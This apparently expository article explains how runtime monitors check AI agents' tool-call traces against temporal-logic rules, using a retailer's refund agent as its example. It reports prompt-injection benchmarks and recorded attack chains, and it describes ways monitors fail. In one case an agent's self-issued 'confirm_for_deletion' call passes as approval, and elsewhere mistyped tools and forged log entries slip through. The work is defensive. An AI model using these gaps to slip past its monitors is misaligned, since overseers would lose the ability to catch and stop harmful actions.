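# Writing workplace rules for AI agents as temporal-logic monitors over tool-call traces

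## What a monitor does, and eight example rules

Runtime verification is a computer science technique for checking a system against written requirements, either while the system runs or afterwards from its logs. A program called a monitor reads the events in a record one by one and gives a verdict on each requirement. Since 2025, researchers and software companies have applied the technique to AI agents, hoping to turn an organization's rules ("a manager approves large refunds") into programs that always give the same verdict on the same record. They usually write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens before, after or until something else.

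### Agents, tool calls and traces

A tool-using agent is a language model that can run other programs, called tools. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model that selects which tool to invoke, with what arguments and in what order. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name and a schema of the arguments it accepts. A tool call specifies the name and arguments, and the server returns a result or an error. The protocol also advises developers to log tool use for audit.

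A monitor reads such a log. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step of an agent's work as four items: the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the sequence. Each recorded step is an event. The events in order form a trace, and the part of a trace recorded so far is a prefix. A session is the work recorded in one trace. The trace leaves out the model's private reasoning, which the monitors of Kekatos and colleagues neither observe nor constrain. A retailer can therefore change models and keep its monitors, as long as the tools stay the same.

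### The refund agent

Suppose that a retailer has an agent that handles returns by email. Its tools find a customer's record, open an order, ask a manager for approval, pay a refund and send an email. The retailer's policy, meaning its whole set of rules, has eight entries:

1. Identification: find the customer before opening an order.
2. Approval: a refund over $100 needs a manager's approval, and each approval serves one refund.
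3. Notice: email the customer within 24 hours of a refund.
4. Payment method: refund only to the original method of payment.
5. Total: refund at most $500 per customer in 30 days.
6. Two persons: whoever requests a refund may not also approve it.
7. Courtesy: be courteous and promise nothing unreasonable.
8. Equal treatment: treat like customers alike.

In a session that breaks no rules, the agent might find the customer, open order 4021, request approval for a $180 refund, receive the manager's approval, refund $180 to the customer's card, and email the customer.

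The eight rules differ in what a monitor needs to check them. Identification requires only the order of two events. Notice and the total also require a clock. Payment method and two persons require comparing values from different events, such as the name on the request and the name on the approval. Courtesy depends on what the words of an email mean, and Kekatos and colleagues place such judgments outside what a monitor of event structure can decide. Equal treatment compares one customer's session with another's, so even a complete and accurate trace of a single session cannot settle it.

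### Why one call is not enough

Most protections for agents work call by call. A typical guardrail denies a payment above some amount, or restricts the agent to a list of permitted tools. Consider such a check on the approval rule, and compare two sessions:

- find, open, approve, refund $180
- find, open, refund $180

The last call is the same in both sessions, including its arguments, so a check that reads only that call must give the same answer in both. If it allows the refund, the unapproved payment in the second session goes through, and if it denies the refund, it blocks the one the manager approved in the first. No check limited to that call can avoid both errors, because the call doesn't show whether the manager approved the refund.

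Including an approval number among the call's arguments would not be enough, because the agent writes the arguments and may write a number that no manager ever issued. To catch this, the check has to look the number up in a register of approvals, which is itself a form of history. Kekatos and colleagues concede that some existing guardrails keep state, and that with enough custom code a programmer can make them check a bounded history. They object that each application then needs its own code, which is hard to audit or reuse.

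The same limit appears in a similar example from the AWS engineer Marc Brooker (2026). He imagines a deterministic check, outside the agent, that caps each refund at the purchase price and allows at most one refund per order. The company can then calculate its greatest possible loss without worrying about prompt injection, in which someone plants hostile instructions in text the agent reads. Checking the price cap requires only the call and the order record, while checking the one-refund limit requires knowing whether the order has already been refunded.

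Memory has a drawback, however, because a monitor that remembers earlier calls can answer the same request differently. Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules, considers one request at a time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) points out that the same request therefore always gets the same answer, which both auditors and automated-reasoning tools rely on. Cedar's analysis tools do not work on conditions about the past.

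### The temporal operators

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, starts from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on an event, such as "this call is a refund". It joins them with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", → for "if … then") and adds operators that refer to other positions in the trace. Four of these look forward and three look back:

| Operator | True at an event when | Example | True on | False on |
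|---|---|---|---|---|
| always, G p | p holds now and at every later event | G ¬refund | find, open, email | find, refund, email |
| eventually, F p | p holds now or at some later event | F email | refund, email | refund, open |
| next, X p | there is a next event and p holds there | X open | find, open, refund | find, refund, open |
| until, p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every event before that | ¬open U find | email, find, open | open, find |
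| previously, Y p | there is a preceding event and p held there | Y approve | approve, refund | approve, open, refund |
| once, O p | p holds now or held at some earlier event | O approve | approve, open, refund | open, refund |
| since, p S q | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every event after that | ¬refund S approve | approve, open, email | approve, refund, email |

In the forward-looking examples, "now" is the first event of the trace, and in the backward-looking ones it is the last. This is the usual convention for finite traces, as described in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025).

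Real rules combine the operators. The identification rule becomes G(open → O find), which means that whenever the agent opens an order, it must have found the customer at that event or an earlier one. On the trace find, open, refund, the implication holds at the first and third events because the agent opens nothing there, and at the second because a find came earlier. On the trace open, find, it fails at the first event, and the later find cannot make the trace comply. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (Roşu, 2012) uses the same pattern, "b implies once a", to express "a before b".

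The table's until example, ¬open U find, resembles the identification rule but is stricter than the retailer intends. Until requires its second part to occur at some point, so a session in which the agent only answers a question about opening hours and never looks anyone up would count as a violation.

The backward-looking version also takes little computation to run. A monitor for G(open → O find) needs a single bit of memory, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 at the first find. If the agent opens an order while the bit is 0, the monitor reports a violation. The monitor can similarly update the value of p Since q at each event. The formula is true if q holds now, or if p holds now and the formula was true at the previous event. Havelund and Roşu's *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* generalizes this step-by-step updating. Its algorithm takes any past-time formula and generates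 a program that tests a finite trace in time proportional to the trace's length, with a constant that depends on the size of the formula.

For approvals, Kekatos and colleagues use the same shape with a variable: for every action a, if a is destructive, then someone has approved a earlier. They tried it on STAC, a public collection of 483 recorded attacks, each a chain of calls that look harmless individually. In one chain, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deletes. The monitor discards the search and the read, keeps the approval and the destructive action, and reports no violation. Another chain is reduced to a single data export with no approval, so the monitor reports a violation.

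The monitor reported no violation on the first chain, even though every chain in the collection is an attack. The "approval" in that chain was one of the agent's own tool calls. The monitor evaluated the formula correctly, but the people who define the predicates have to decide whether a call with that name should count as approval.

The refund agent's approval rule also lets one approval cover any number of refunds. The trace approve, refund, refund satisfies G(refund → O approve), even though the manager approved only one payment, because O ("once") stays true after the first approval.

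### Checking a finished trace and checking before a call

In *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, Basin, Krstić and colleagues distinguish offline monitors, which run after the system has stopped and have the complete log, from online monitors, which run alongside the system and have only the log so far. Any online monitor can also serve offline if someone replays the log to it. Kekatos and colleagues did this in the STAC experiment, feeding old recordings to an existing monitor without running an agent.

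A formula is either true or false on a finished trace, but on a prefix it can be permanently satisfied, permanently violated, or undecided. Consider the prefix find, open, refund $180, in a session with one customer and no approval. The identification rule is permanently satisfied, since nothing the agent does later can undo the find. The approval rule is permanently violated. Ignoring its 24-hour limit, the notice rule is undecided, because the email has not been sent but still could be. A program that treated each prefix as a finished trace would report a violation of the notice rule after every refund.

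Online checking lets a company stop a bad refund before the money leaves. In Elkoussy and Perez's system, the monitor adds the agent's proposed call to the prefix and tests the longer sequence. The call runs only if it would not definitively violate any rule that a prefix can decide. No prefix can refute a rule such as "every search is eventually followed by a citation", so the monitor has to wait until the session ends to check it. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that sits between an agent and its tools and checks LTL rules on the order of calls, requires the agent to call "done" to finish. It blocks that call while the task is incomplete, so any outstanding duty is due when the agent calls "done".

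Checking early also means checking with less information. Before a refund runs, there is no result to show whether the payment succeeded. An offline monitor can check the result, but it can only report a violation because the refund has already run.

### Origins

Temporal logic entered computer science as a way to reason about programs. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) adapted a logic of tenses and argued that the prevailing notions of program correctness reduce to invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the run, and eventuality means that one situation will at some point follow another. Pnueli's example of eventuality was an operating system that must eventually grant every request, and the notice rule has the same form. Two later lines of work applied the logic to rules about organizations. In process mining, which compares a company's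 event logs with its intended workflows, DECLARE (2007) let analysts state constraints in LTL over finite traces. Elkoussy and Perez say it directly motivated their own language. Basin and colleagues have spent more than a decade developing MonPoly, a monitor for security and compliance policies whose logic adds time windows and variables over data to the operators above.

Papers on monitoring tool-using agents began to appear in 2025. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposed an inspection layer that turns an agent's raw inputs and outputs into formal events. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) tested temporal rules on a Google demonstration in which three agents share the work of greeting a user, reporting the weather and saying goodbye. One rule required a transfer to the greeting agent to be followed by a call to the greeting tool at the next event and a transfer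 back at the event after that. With a strong model in all three agents, ten runs produced no violations. With a small model in two of the three, some of the ten runs broke the rules, mostly because agents called tools in the wrong order or handoffs failed. The trial was tiny and used a tutorial program, but the monitor caught the errors without comparing any text.

Commercial products followed in 2026. In August, AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's past actions, and introduced it as "runtime verification for AI agents". AWS's own agent platform now runs such rules. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits an agent to sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the previous hour. In November, NVIDIA's OpenShell project, which confines agents to a sandbox, announced that it was adopting Cedar. *Cedar as the policy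 language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives a path to temporal policies as one of the reasons.

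## Recording a trace the rules can refer to

A monitor can check a rule only if the trace contains the facts the rule mentions. Under the AWS rule on selling shares, for example, a monitor would accept an approval to sell ten shares as approval to sell ten thousand if the log left out the number. Whoever designs the log therefore decides, before anyone writes a formula, which rules a monitor can check.

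### Which steps to log

For a refund, the agent proposes the call, a guardrail checks it, a manager may approve it, the payment system runs it, and a result comes back. The approval rule applies to the proposal, because the manager has to agree before the money leaves. The notice and total rules apply to the result, because a refund that the bank rejects requires no email and doesn't count toward the customer's $500 limit.

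*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) keeps all of these steps in one record per action. Each record has eight parts: the proposed call, the policy checks and their outcomes, the human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the documents and earlier outputs that fed into it, the versions of the code, and the agent that delegated the task, if any. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also lists user instructions and messages between agents among the things a trace should cover.

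Designers disagree about whether to record the model's reasoning in the trace. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between model versions, it raises privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The logging framework *AgentTrace* (2026) includes it. The refund agent's rules don't need it, since they concern only what the agent does and writes.

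Every one of the eight rules needs the name of the tool and the event's position in the trace. The other fields differ:

| Rule | Further fields |
|---|---|
| Identification | customer found, customer who owns the opened order |
| Approval | order, amount, approval number, approver |
| Notice | customer, time and result of the refund, time and recipient of the email |
| Payment method | order, destination of the refund, original method from the order record |
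| Total | customer, amount, time and result of every refund in the last 30 days |
| Two persons | requester, approver, approval number that links them |
| Courtesy | full text of each email, though no field settles the verdict |
| Equal treatment | circumstances and outcomes of many customers |

The formula G(open → O find) uses no customer field, so it holds even when the agent finds Ann's record and then opens Ben's order. A monitor can catch that mistake only if both events include a customer.

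### Where a session begins and ends

If the retailer recorded all its customers in one trace without marking which customer each event belonged to, the first customer lookup of the day would satisfy the identification rule for everyone who followed. Kekatos and colleagues put all 483 STAC attacks into a single log, so they attached a case number to every event. That way, an approval in one attack could not count as approval for a deletion in another.

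Sessions can also be too short. Suppose the retailer starts a new trace with each conversation. A customer asks for a refund on Monday, the manager approves it that evening, and the agent pays on Tuesday in a new conversation. The monitor reports a violation because Monday's approval is in a different trace. The notice rule needs the trace to stay open for 24 hours after a refund, and the total rule needs 30 days of history.

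One long trace per customer solves these problems but weakens the identification rule, since a find from last month would now satisfy the rule for an order opened today. The retailer can log a "start" event at the beginning of each conversation and change the rule to G(open → (¬start S find)), meaning that whenever the agent opens an order, it has already found the customer and no new conversation has started since. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) uses the same method for agents that review software. When the testing agent turns to a new version of the code, it logs a "pending" event, and the old version's test result no longer counts.

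A designer may also want to leave out events that no rule mentions. Kekatos and colleagues dropped every call that matched none of their categories, which left 357 events for the 483 STAC attacks. This was safe because their rules depended only on whether an approval had come earlier, not on how many events came in between. It would not be safe for a rule with "next" or "previously", because removing an event makes the events on either side of it adjacent. For rules with time limits, the remaining events have to keep their original times.

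### Who writes each field

The agent writes the arguments of its own calls, so the payment system should report whether the money moved, and the approval system should report who approved what. Text from outsiders, such as a customer's email or a web page, must not count as evidence that something happened.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies this principle to consent under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In its system, C-Trace, only the application's opt-in mechanism can write a consent event. When a user types "I already consented to marketing yesterday", the trace records only a user message, so the monitor blocks the marketing email that follows.

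Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend cryptographically signing each approval to tie the approver's identity to the specific action. A manager's signature on a $180 refund for order 4021 would be useless for any other refund. They also protect the log by including in each entry a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the entry before it. If anyone later edits, deletes or reorders entries, the hashes no longer match. The full system detected all such tampering in their tests and added about 48 microseconds per event. It cannot show that every event reached the recorder, and an intruder who controls the machine can still add false entries.

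### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well existing recordings support rules about the past, using AgentDojo and R-Judge as well as STAC. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in the material an agent reads can make it carry out an attacker's task, and records whether each attack succeeded. Its tasks involve banking, the chat program Slack, travel and office work. R-Judge contains 571 agent records labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

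Each of their five rules required an approval earlier in the trace for one kind of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. Their program classified tools by keywords in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer", and recognized approvals the same way.

The main test used AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, working without any defence. The monitor reported a violation in 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks, or 70.1%. In about half of the successful attacks, the first report came before the final harmful call, early enough in principle to prevent it. It also reported violations in 36 of 123 harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of 29.3%. That estimate is rough because there were so few harmless runs (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). Kekatos and colleagues consider the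 rules good enough to pick out runs for human review but not to block actions.

Results varied widely between tasks. In banking, the monitor caught 97.4% of successful attacks, but its false-alarm rate was 79.2%. In travel, where agents rarely move money or send data out, it caught 16.5%, with a false-alarm rate of 11.1%. On R-Judge, the rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones, mostly because the harm in those records lies in the meaning of the text.

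The false alarms have a simple logical cause. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals at all, so "O approve" is false at every event. The rule G(risky → O approve) then means the same as G ¬risky, which forbids every risky action. A plain list of forbidden tool names would give the same verdicts. An honest banking task moves money just as an attack does, and nothing in these five rules can separate them. The 70.1% therefore measures how often successful attacks involve a risky kind of action, and it is no evidence for or against temporal logic. (Rules that compared the payee with earlier account data did better, as the section on data values describes.)

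### Mistakes in typing the tools

Assigning each tool to a kind of event is called typing, and a small mistake in it can change many verdicts. The first keyword list for approvals included "ack", short for "acknowledge". Those letters also occur in "Slack", so tools such as invite_user_to_slack counted as approvals. Each of the 595 calls to such tools stopped the rules from raising alarms for the rest of its run. The keyword "transaction", meant for payments, also matched tools that only list past transactions. Before Kekatos and colleagues corrected these errors, the monitor caught 61.6% of the successful attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 31.7%.

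They then compared the corrected keywords with hand labels for 54 tools. The two agreed exactly on 47. Finally, they repeated the experiment with other ways of typing the tools:

| Typing | Successful AgentDojo attacks caught | AgentDojo false-alarm rate | STAC attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected keywords | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Keywords, with hand labels for the 54 tools | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
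| Keywords, ignoring tools that match several kinds | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

With more accurate labels, the monitor caught more attacks and raised more false alarms. This is expected when the rules forbid every risky action, because a monitor that recognizes more risky tools reports more often, whether or not the run is an attack.

A second monitor would not have exposed the keyword errors. On STAC, four programs, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, reported violations in the same 347 attacks. All four read the same typed log, so their agreement confirms that they evaluate the formula correctly but does not test whether the types are correct. The retailer has only a handful of tools, so it can assign each one a type by hand instead of using keywords.

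### Why the approvals are missing

Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC attacks and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. None of the three collections includes real times, the state of the system before and after an action, or whether an action can be undone. The recipient of a payment or message was identifiable in 38.8% of AgentDojo runs and 58.4% of STAC attacks.

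A better search would not have found approvals in AgentDojo, because each run has exactly one user message, which sets the task, so the user cannot respond to anything the agent proposes. STAC averages 2.61 user messages per attack. When the researchers searched the user messages instead of the tool names, they found clear permission in 39 attacks, but it came before the harmful step in only 3.

The control was τ-bench, a collection of 1,980 customer-service runs for airlines and shops. Its policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything, and its runs average 7.08 user messages. In 52.5% of the runs, the user explicitly gave permission before the agent made a change. So agent traces can contain approvals when someone is there to give them. τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot show whether the five rules would catch them when approvals are present.

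None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so a log of tool calls alone would have missed all of these permissions. A company whose users approve actions in conversation has to log the conversation too. Logging the conversation would not be enough for the refund agent, because it needs the manager's approval and a customer's "yes, go ahead" only confirms what the customer wants.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object acted on, the recipient, the source of the information, an approval number, a session number, the state before, the state after, and a trust domain, which separates trusted systems from other origins. All twelve are available when the agent calls a tool, so recording them adds little overhead. The list covers most of what the refund agent's first six rules require but has no separate field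 for an amount. The retailer would have to add one, because the approval rule starts at $100 and the total rule adds up refunds.

### Labels that a program has to guess

Some rules depend on facts that no tool reports directly, such as whether a message contains personal data. C-Trace has six kinds of event: user messages, assistant messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and requests for erasure. As each event arrives, the monitor labels it with the categories of personal data it contains, such as an email address or a date of birth, and the purposes it serves, such as support or marketing. A program called an extractor finds the data categories. The purposes come mainly from a table where the company assigns each tool a purpose.

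Kahani and colleagues express four GDPR principles over these labels:

- Consent: before the agent processes personal data for a purpose, the person must have consented to that purpose, unless the company has another lawful basis for it.
- Purpose limitation: every purpose must be one that the company has declared.
- Data minimization: a tool call may contain only the categories that its purposes require.
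- Erasure: after a person asks for erasure, no later event may disclose that person's identity.

The tests of C-Trace covered four agents, for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank, with 400 attack conversations each. The agents were set to obey every request, so only the monitor could prevent a violation. When the labels were correct, C-Trace blocked every violation and raised no false alarms on harmless conversations.

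Then they introduced errors. In one test they deleted each data category with a probability of 10, 25 or 50%, and counted how many real violations the monitor missed. In another they added wrong categories at the same rates and counted false alarms. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four agents:

| | 10% errors | 25% errors | 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent violations missed | 5–10% | 12–28% | 37–53% |
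| Purpose violations missed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimization violations missed | 2–3% | 8–24% | 20–45% |
| Erasure violations missed | 0–12% | 12–33% | 16–60% |
| False-alarm rate | 0–16% | 0–24% | 0–54% |

A missing label can hide a violation because the consent rule applies only to events labelled as containing personal data. If the extractor overlooks the email address in a marketing call, the rule doesn't check that call. The purpose rule was unaffected because it never uses the data categories. The deletions were random, but a real extractor may fail repeatedly on the same kind of text, so the figures for a real deployment could be quite different. Kahani and colleagues advise companies to test the extractor on their own traffic and to consider blocking when a high-risk category is in doubt.

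C-Trace also keeps two traces. The audit trace contains everything the monitor observed, and the accepted trace leaves out the calls the monitor blocked. The refund agent needs both. The total rule should use the accepted trace, because otherwise a blocked $400 refund would use up most of the customer's monthly allowance. A reviewer looking for suspicious behaviour would want the audit trace, which includes the blocked attempt.

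### Several agents at once

So far each trace has been a single sequence. Suppose the retailer now divides the work between an approvals agent, which passes on the manager's decisions, and a payments agent. The manager approves a $180 refund, and the approvals agent tells the payments agent. The manager then withdraws the approval, and the approvals agent sends a second message, but the payments agent pays the refund before that message arrives. A log sorted by clock time lists approve, withdraw, refund, but a log sorted by when the payments agent learned of each event lists approve, refund, withdraw.

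In Bollig's model, each agent's events have a fixed order, and a message is sent before it is received. One event precedes another only if a chain of these steps connects them. No chain connects the withdrawal and the refund, so neither comes first. The events are therefore partially ordered, and any sequence that respects that order describes the run equally well. Better clocks would not help, because the time of an event does not show which other agents had heard of it.

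Bollig's Causal Past Logic evaluates a rule from the deciding agent's position. It keeps "previously" and "since", which follow the history of one agent, and adds the operator @A(p), which is true when p holds at the latest event of agent A that the deciding agent has heard about, directly or through others. The payments agent could check @Approvals(¬withdraw S approve) before each refund. This condition becomes true when the payments agent learns of an approval and stays true until it learns of a withdrawal.

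To compute this, each agent keeps a list, called a vector clock, of how many events of every other agent it has heard about. It also keeps the truth value of each part of the formula at the latest of those events. It attaches both to every message, and the receiver copies the entries whose counts are higher than its own. In the example, the payments agent's count for the approvals agent is 2, for the approval and the message about it. The withdrawal is event 3, so it does not yet affect the result. Messages can arrive out of order without causing errors, because an older message has lower counts and cannot overwrite newer information.

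Bollig proved that the computed value always agrees with the formula's definition, and checked the proof in Lean, a proof language. With four agents and a realistic rule, the monitor took less than a tenth of a millisecond per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, going from 2 agents to 32 increased the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

The check still lets the payments agent pay after the manager has withdrawn the approval. It is a fair test of whether the agent acted properly on the information it had, but it does not protect the retailer's money. To protect the money, the payments agent would have to ask the approvals agent to lock the approval before each payment so that the manager could not withdraw it.

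### Lost and late events

Events can also fail to reach the monitor. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor that treats an incomplete record as complete may miss violations or report false ones. If the refund agent's log loses an approval, the monitor reports a violation that never happened. If it loses the refund, the monitor has no refund to check. Some losses matter less. If the agent looked up the same customer three times, losing one lookup changes nothing. In *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026), a rule's sensitivity to loss similarly depends on whether the events it relies on are irreplaceable or interchangeable.

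A monitor could hold incoming events for a while and sort them before checking, but this delays every verdict, even those the available events already settle. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) uses a third truth value, "unknown", for gaps in what the monitor has received. Suppose a rule requires a manager to approve refunds beforehand, and the first event to arrive is a $180 refund made at 3 p.m. Whether a manager approved it is unknown, and so is the verdict. If an approval from 2:50 p.m. arrives late, the rule is satisfied. If later messages establish that there was no approval before 3 p.m., the rule is violated. Once a verdict is true or false, later messages never overturn it.

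Each part of the system numbers its reports so that the monitor can detect missing ones. A jump from 4 to 6 means that report 5 is late or lost. A part with nothing to report occasionally sends an "alive" message with its current number, which lets the monitor distinguish silence from loss. If a report never arrives, the verdict may stay unknown permanently. The method assumes that every part reports honestly, so the precautions about who writes each field are still necessary.

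Before a refund runs, the retailer has to decide how to treat an unknown verdict. Holding the payment usually causes little trouble, since the monitor can query the approval system directly. An auditor working months later may not be able to do that. For such cases, *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes strong compliance from conditional compliance, which depends on events missing from the log. If the approval log was down for an hour and the agent paid $180 during that time, the auditor can record that the session complies if the manager approved the refund, and then ask the manager.

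## Deciding whether a rule can be judged while the agent is still working

Even with a complete trace, a monitor may not be able to reach a verdict while the agent is still working. That also depends on the rule's logical form, so a designer can work out in advance which verdicts the monitor will be able to give.

The theory grew out of work on programs that run without end, such as operating systems, and it treats every trace as the start of an infinite sequence. An agent's sessions do end, and some verdicts are settled only then. But while the agent is working, the trace doesn't show how much is still to come, so treating it as unending works well.

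### Good prefixes and bad prefixes

A prefix of a trace is bad for a rule if every possible continuation violates the rule, and good if every possible continuation satisfies it. For example, an unapproved $180 refund makes a prefix bad for the approval rule, and any email makes a prefix good for F email ("an email is eventually sent"). Neither status can change as the trace continues, so a monitor that reports only these two cases never has to withdraw a verdict.

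Three classes of rule follow:

- In a safety rule, every violating trace has a bad prefix, so each violation shows at some definite event.
- In a co-safety rule, every satisfying trace has a good prefix.
- A liveness rule has no bad prefixes at all. Whatever has happened so far, the agent could still go on to satisfy it.

Alpern and Schneider gave safety and liveness their formal definitions in the 1980s, as Bauer (2010) recounts in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*.

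Any rule of the form "always" followed by a condition on the present and past is a safety rule. The monitor can evaluate the condition at each event, and no later event can undo the first failure. The identification, approval, payment-method, total and two-person rules all have this form.

The stricter identification formula, ¬open U find, is a co-safety rule instead. Any trace that satisfies it contains a find, and the prefix up to that find is good. It isn't a safety rule. If the session in which the agent only answers questions about opening hours went on forever, it would violate the formula, but not at any particular event, since a find could always come next.

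### A rule that never gets a verdict

Without its 24-hour limit, the notice rule requires the agent to eventually confirm every refund by email, written G(refund → F email). No prefix, however long, is good or bad for this rule.

The prefix isn't bad, because the agent could next send one email and then look up orders forever. That email would come after every refund in the prefix, and there would be no further refunds, so the whole trace would satisfy the rule.

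It isn't good either, because the agent could next pay one refund and then look up orders forever. No email would ever follow that refund, so the whole trace would violate the rule.

A monitor for this rule would therefore report "undecided" after every event, even after thirty unconfirmed refunds in a row.

The argument assumes that any event can follow any other. If the payment tool sent the email itself, the second continuation could not happen, and the rule would hold in every session. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) therefore define what a monitor can decide relative to a model of the system, and treat the case where anything can happen as the classical one.

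Restoring the deadline turns the rule into a safety rule. If a trace violates it, some refund at time t has no email by t + 24 hours. Times in a trace never decrease, so once an event occurs after that deadline, no later event can supply the email in time, and the prefix ending at that event is bad. The proof would fail if infinitely many events could occur within the 24 hours, because the trace would never reach an event past the deadline. Bollig therefore admits only traces whose times eventually pass every limit. In practice the monitor also needs a clock, in case the agent stops producing events.

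Adding a 24-hour deadline changes what the rule requires, because an email sent in the 25th hour is now a violation. A company with no preference between 24 and 48 hours still has to choose a number to get a verdict.

### Monitorable rules

A rule is monitorable if every prefix has some continuation that leads to a final verdict. The idea goes back to Pnueli and Zaks (2006). Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart developed it in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), where they call a prefix "ugly" if no continuation of it leads to a final verdict, so a monitorable rule has no ugly prefixes. The rule G(refund → F email) is not monitorable because every prefix is ugly.

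All safety rules are monitorable. If every continuation of a prefix satisfies the rule, the prefix is already good. Otherwise some continuation violates the rule and, because it is a safety rule, that continuation has a bad prefix. If the bad prefix is longer than the original one, the agent could still reach it through further events. If not, the original prefix starts with it and is also bad. So every prefix either has a verdict or can be extended to one that does. The same proof works for co-safety rules if "good" is swapped with "bad" and "satisfies" with "violates".

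Some rules that are neither safety nor co-safety rules are also monitorable. Suppose the retailer requires the agent to confirm each refund by email before it pays another one: G(refund → X(¬refund U email)). Two refunds with no email between them form a bad prefix, and the agent could add two refunds to any prefix, so a final verdict can always still be reached. The rule isn't a safety rule, because an agent that pays one refund and then answers questions forever, never sending the email, violates it without a bad prefix. It isn't a co-safety rule either, because an agent that never pays a refund satisfies it, but no prefix is good, since the agent could always break the rule later.

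This rule is easier to handle in two parts. The safety part forbids a second refund before an email, and the liveness part requires an email eventually. Alpern and Schneider's decomposition theorem states that every rule is the conjunction of a safety rule and a liveness rule. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives a new proof of the theorem based on prefixes. A monitor can stop the second refund while the agent is working. It can catch an agent that never confirms its last refund only if there is a deadline or the session ends.

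A monitorable rule may also be useless for catching mistakes. For example, F approve ∨ G ¬refund requires that either a manager approves something at some point or the agent never pays a refund. An approval permanently satisfies the rule, and one could come after any prefix, so the rule is monitorable. For the same reason, it has no bad prefix, so its monitor can never report a violation.

| Rule | Class | Possible final verdicts |
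|---|---|---|
| G(open → O find) | safety | satisfied, violated |
| ¬open U find | co-safety | satisfied, violated |
| F email | co-safety and liveness | satisfied |
| F approve ∨ G ¬refund | liveness, monitorable | satisfied |
| G(refund → X(¬refund U email)) | outside all three, monitorable | violated |
| G(refund → F email) | liveness, not monitorable | none |

Combining rules can hide one that cannot be monitored. "Never delete an order, and confirm every refund eventually" is monitorable because a deletion would violate it after any prefix, but its monitor catches only deletions and still cannot detect missing confirmation emails. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) describes the general case, in which forbidding a single event makes any rule monitorable, even if that event never occurs in practice. A designer should therefore test each rule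 before combining them.

Rules that never get a verdict are common. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from specifications that other researchers had collected. For 43 of them (44 by a later count in the same article), the monitor had a single state and always reported "undecided". The specifications are based on patterns such as "an event P must always be followed by an event Q", which is the notice rule without its deadline.

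### Running a monitor by hand

A three-state monitor can check the rule that each refund needs an email before the next refund. In "clear", no refund still needs an email. In "owing", one refund needs an email. In "broken", the agent has paid another refund before the email for the previous one. The monitor starts in "clear". A refund moves it from "clear" to "owing", an email moves it back, and a refund in "owing" moves it to "broken", where it stays. Every other event leaves the state unchanged.

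With three verdicts, "clear" and "owing" both count as undecided, although the agent has a duty outstanding in one and not in the other. A four-valued scheme splits "undecided" according to what the verdict would be if the trace stopped at that event. Here are both schemes on a five-event trace:

| Event | State afterwards | Three-valued verdict | Four-valued verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| find | clear | undecided | currently satisfied |
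| refund $40 | owing | undecided | currently violated |
| email | clear | undecided | currently satisfied |
| refund $25 | owing | undecided | currently violated |
| open | owing | undecided | currently violated |

Had the fifth event been another refund, the monitor would have reached "broken", and both schemes would have reported a permanent violation.

The word "currently" matters because a monitor that reported plain "satisfied" and "violated" would have reversed its verdict three times in this short session. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013) object in *From propositional to first-order monitoring* that users cannot trust verdicts that may flip. The survey *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) calls the provisional verdicts "presumably true" and "presumably false", but "presumably false" is rather strong for an agent that has just paid a refund and is about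 to write the email. A provisional violation is better read as an unfinished task. The retailer's staff could use a list of these tasks to find customers still waiting for an email, without concluding that the agent broke the rule.

A prefix can be undecided without being ugly. A monitor for ¬open U find is undecided after ten emails, but the next event could satisfy or violate the rule. There is usually no reason to switch a monitor off unless the prefix is ugly.

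### What changes when the session ends

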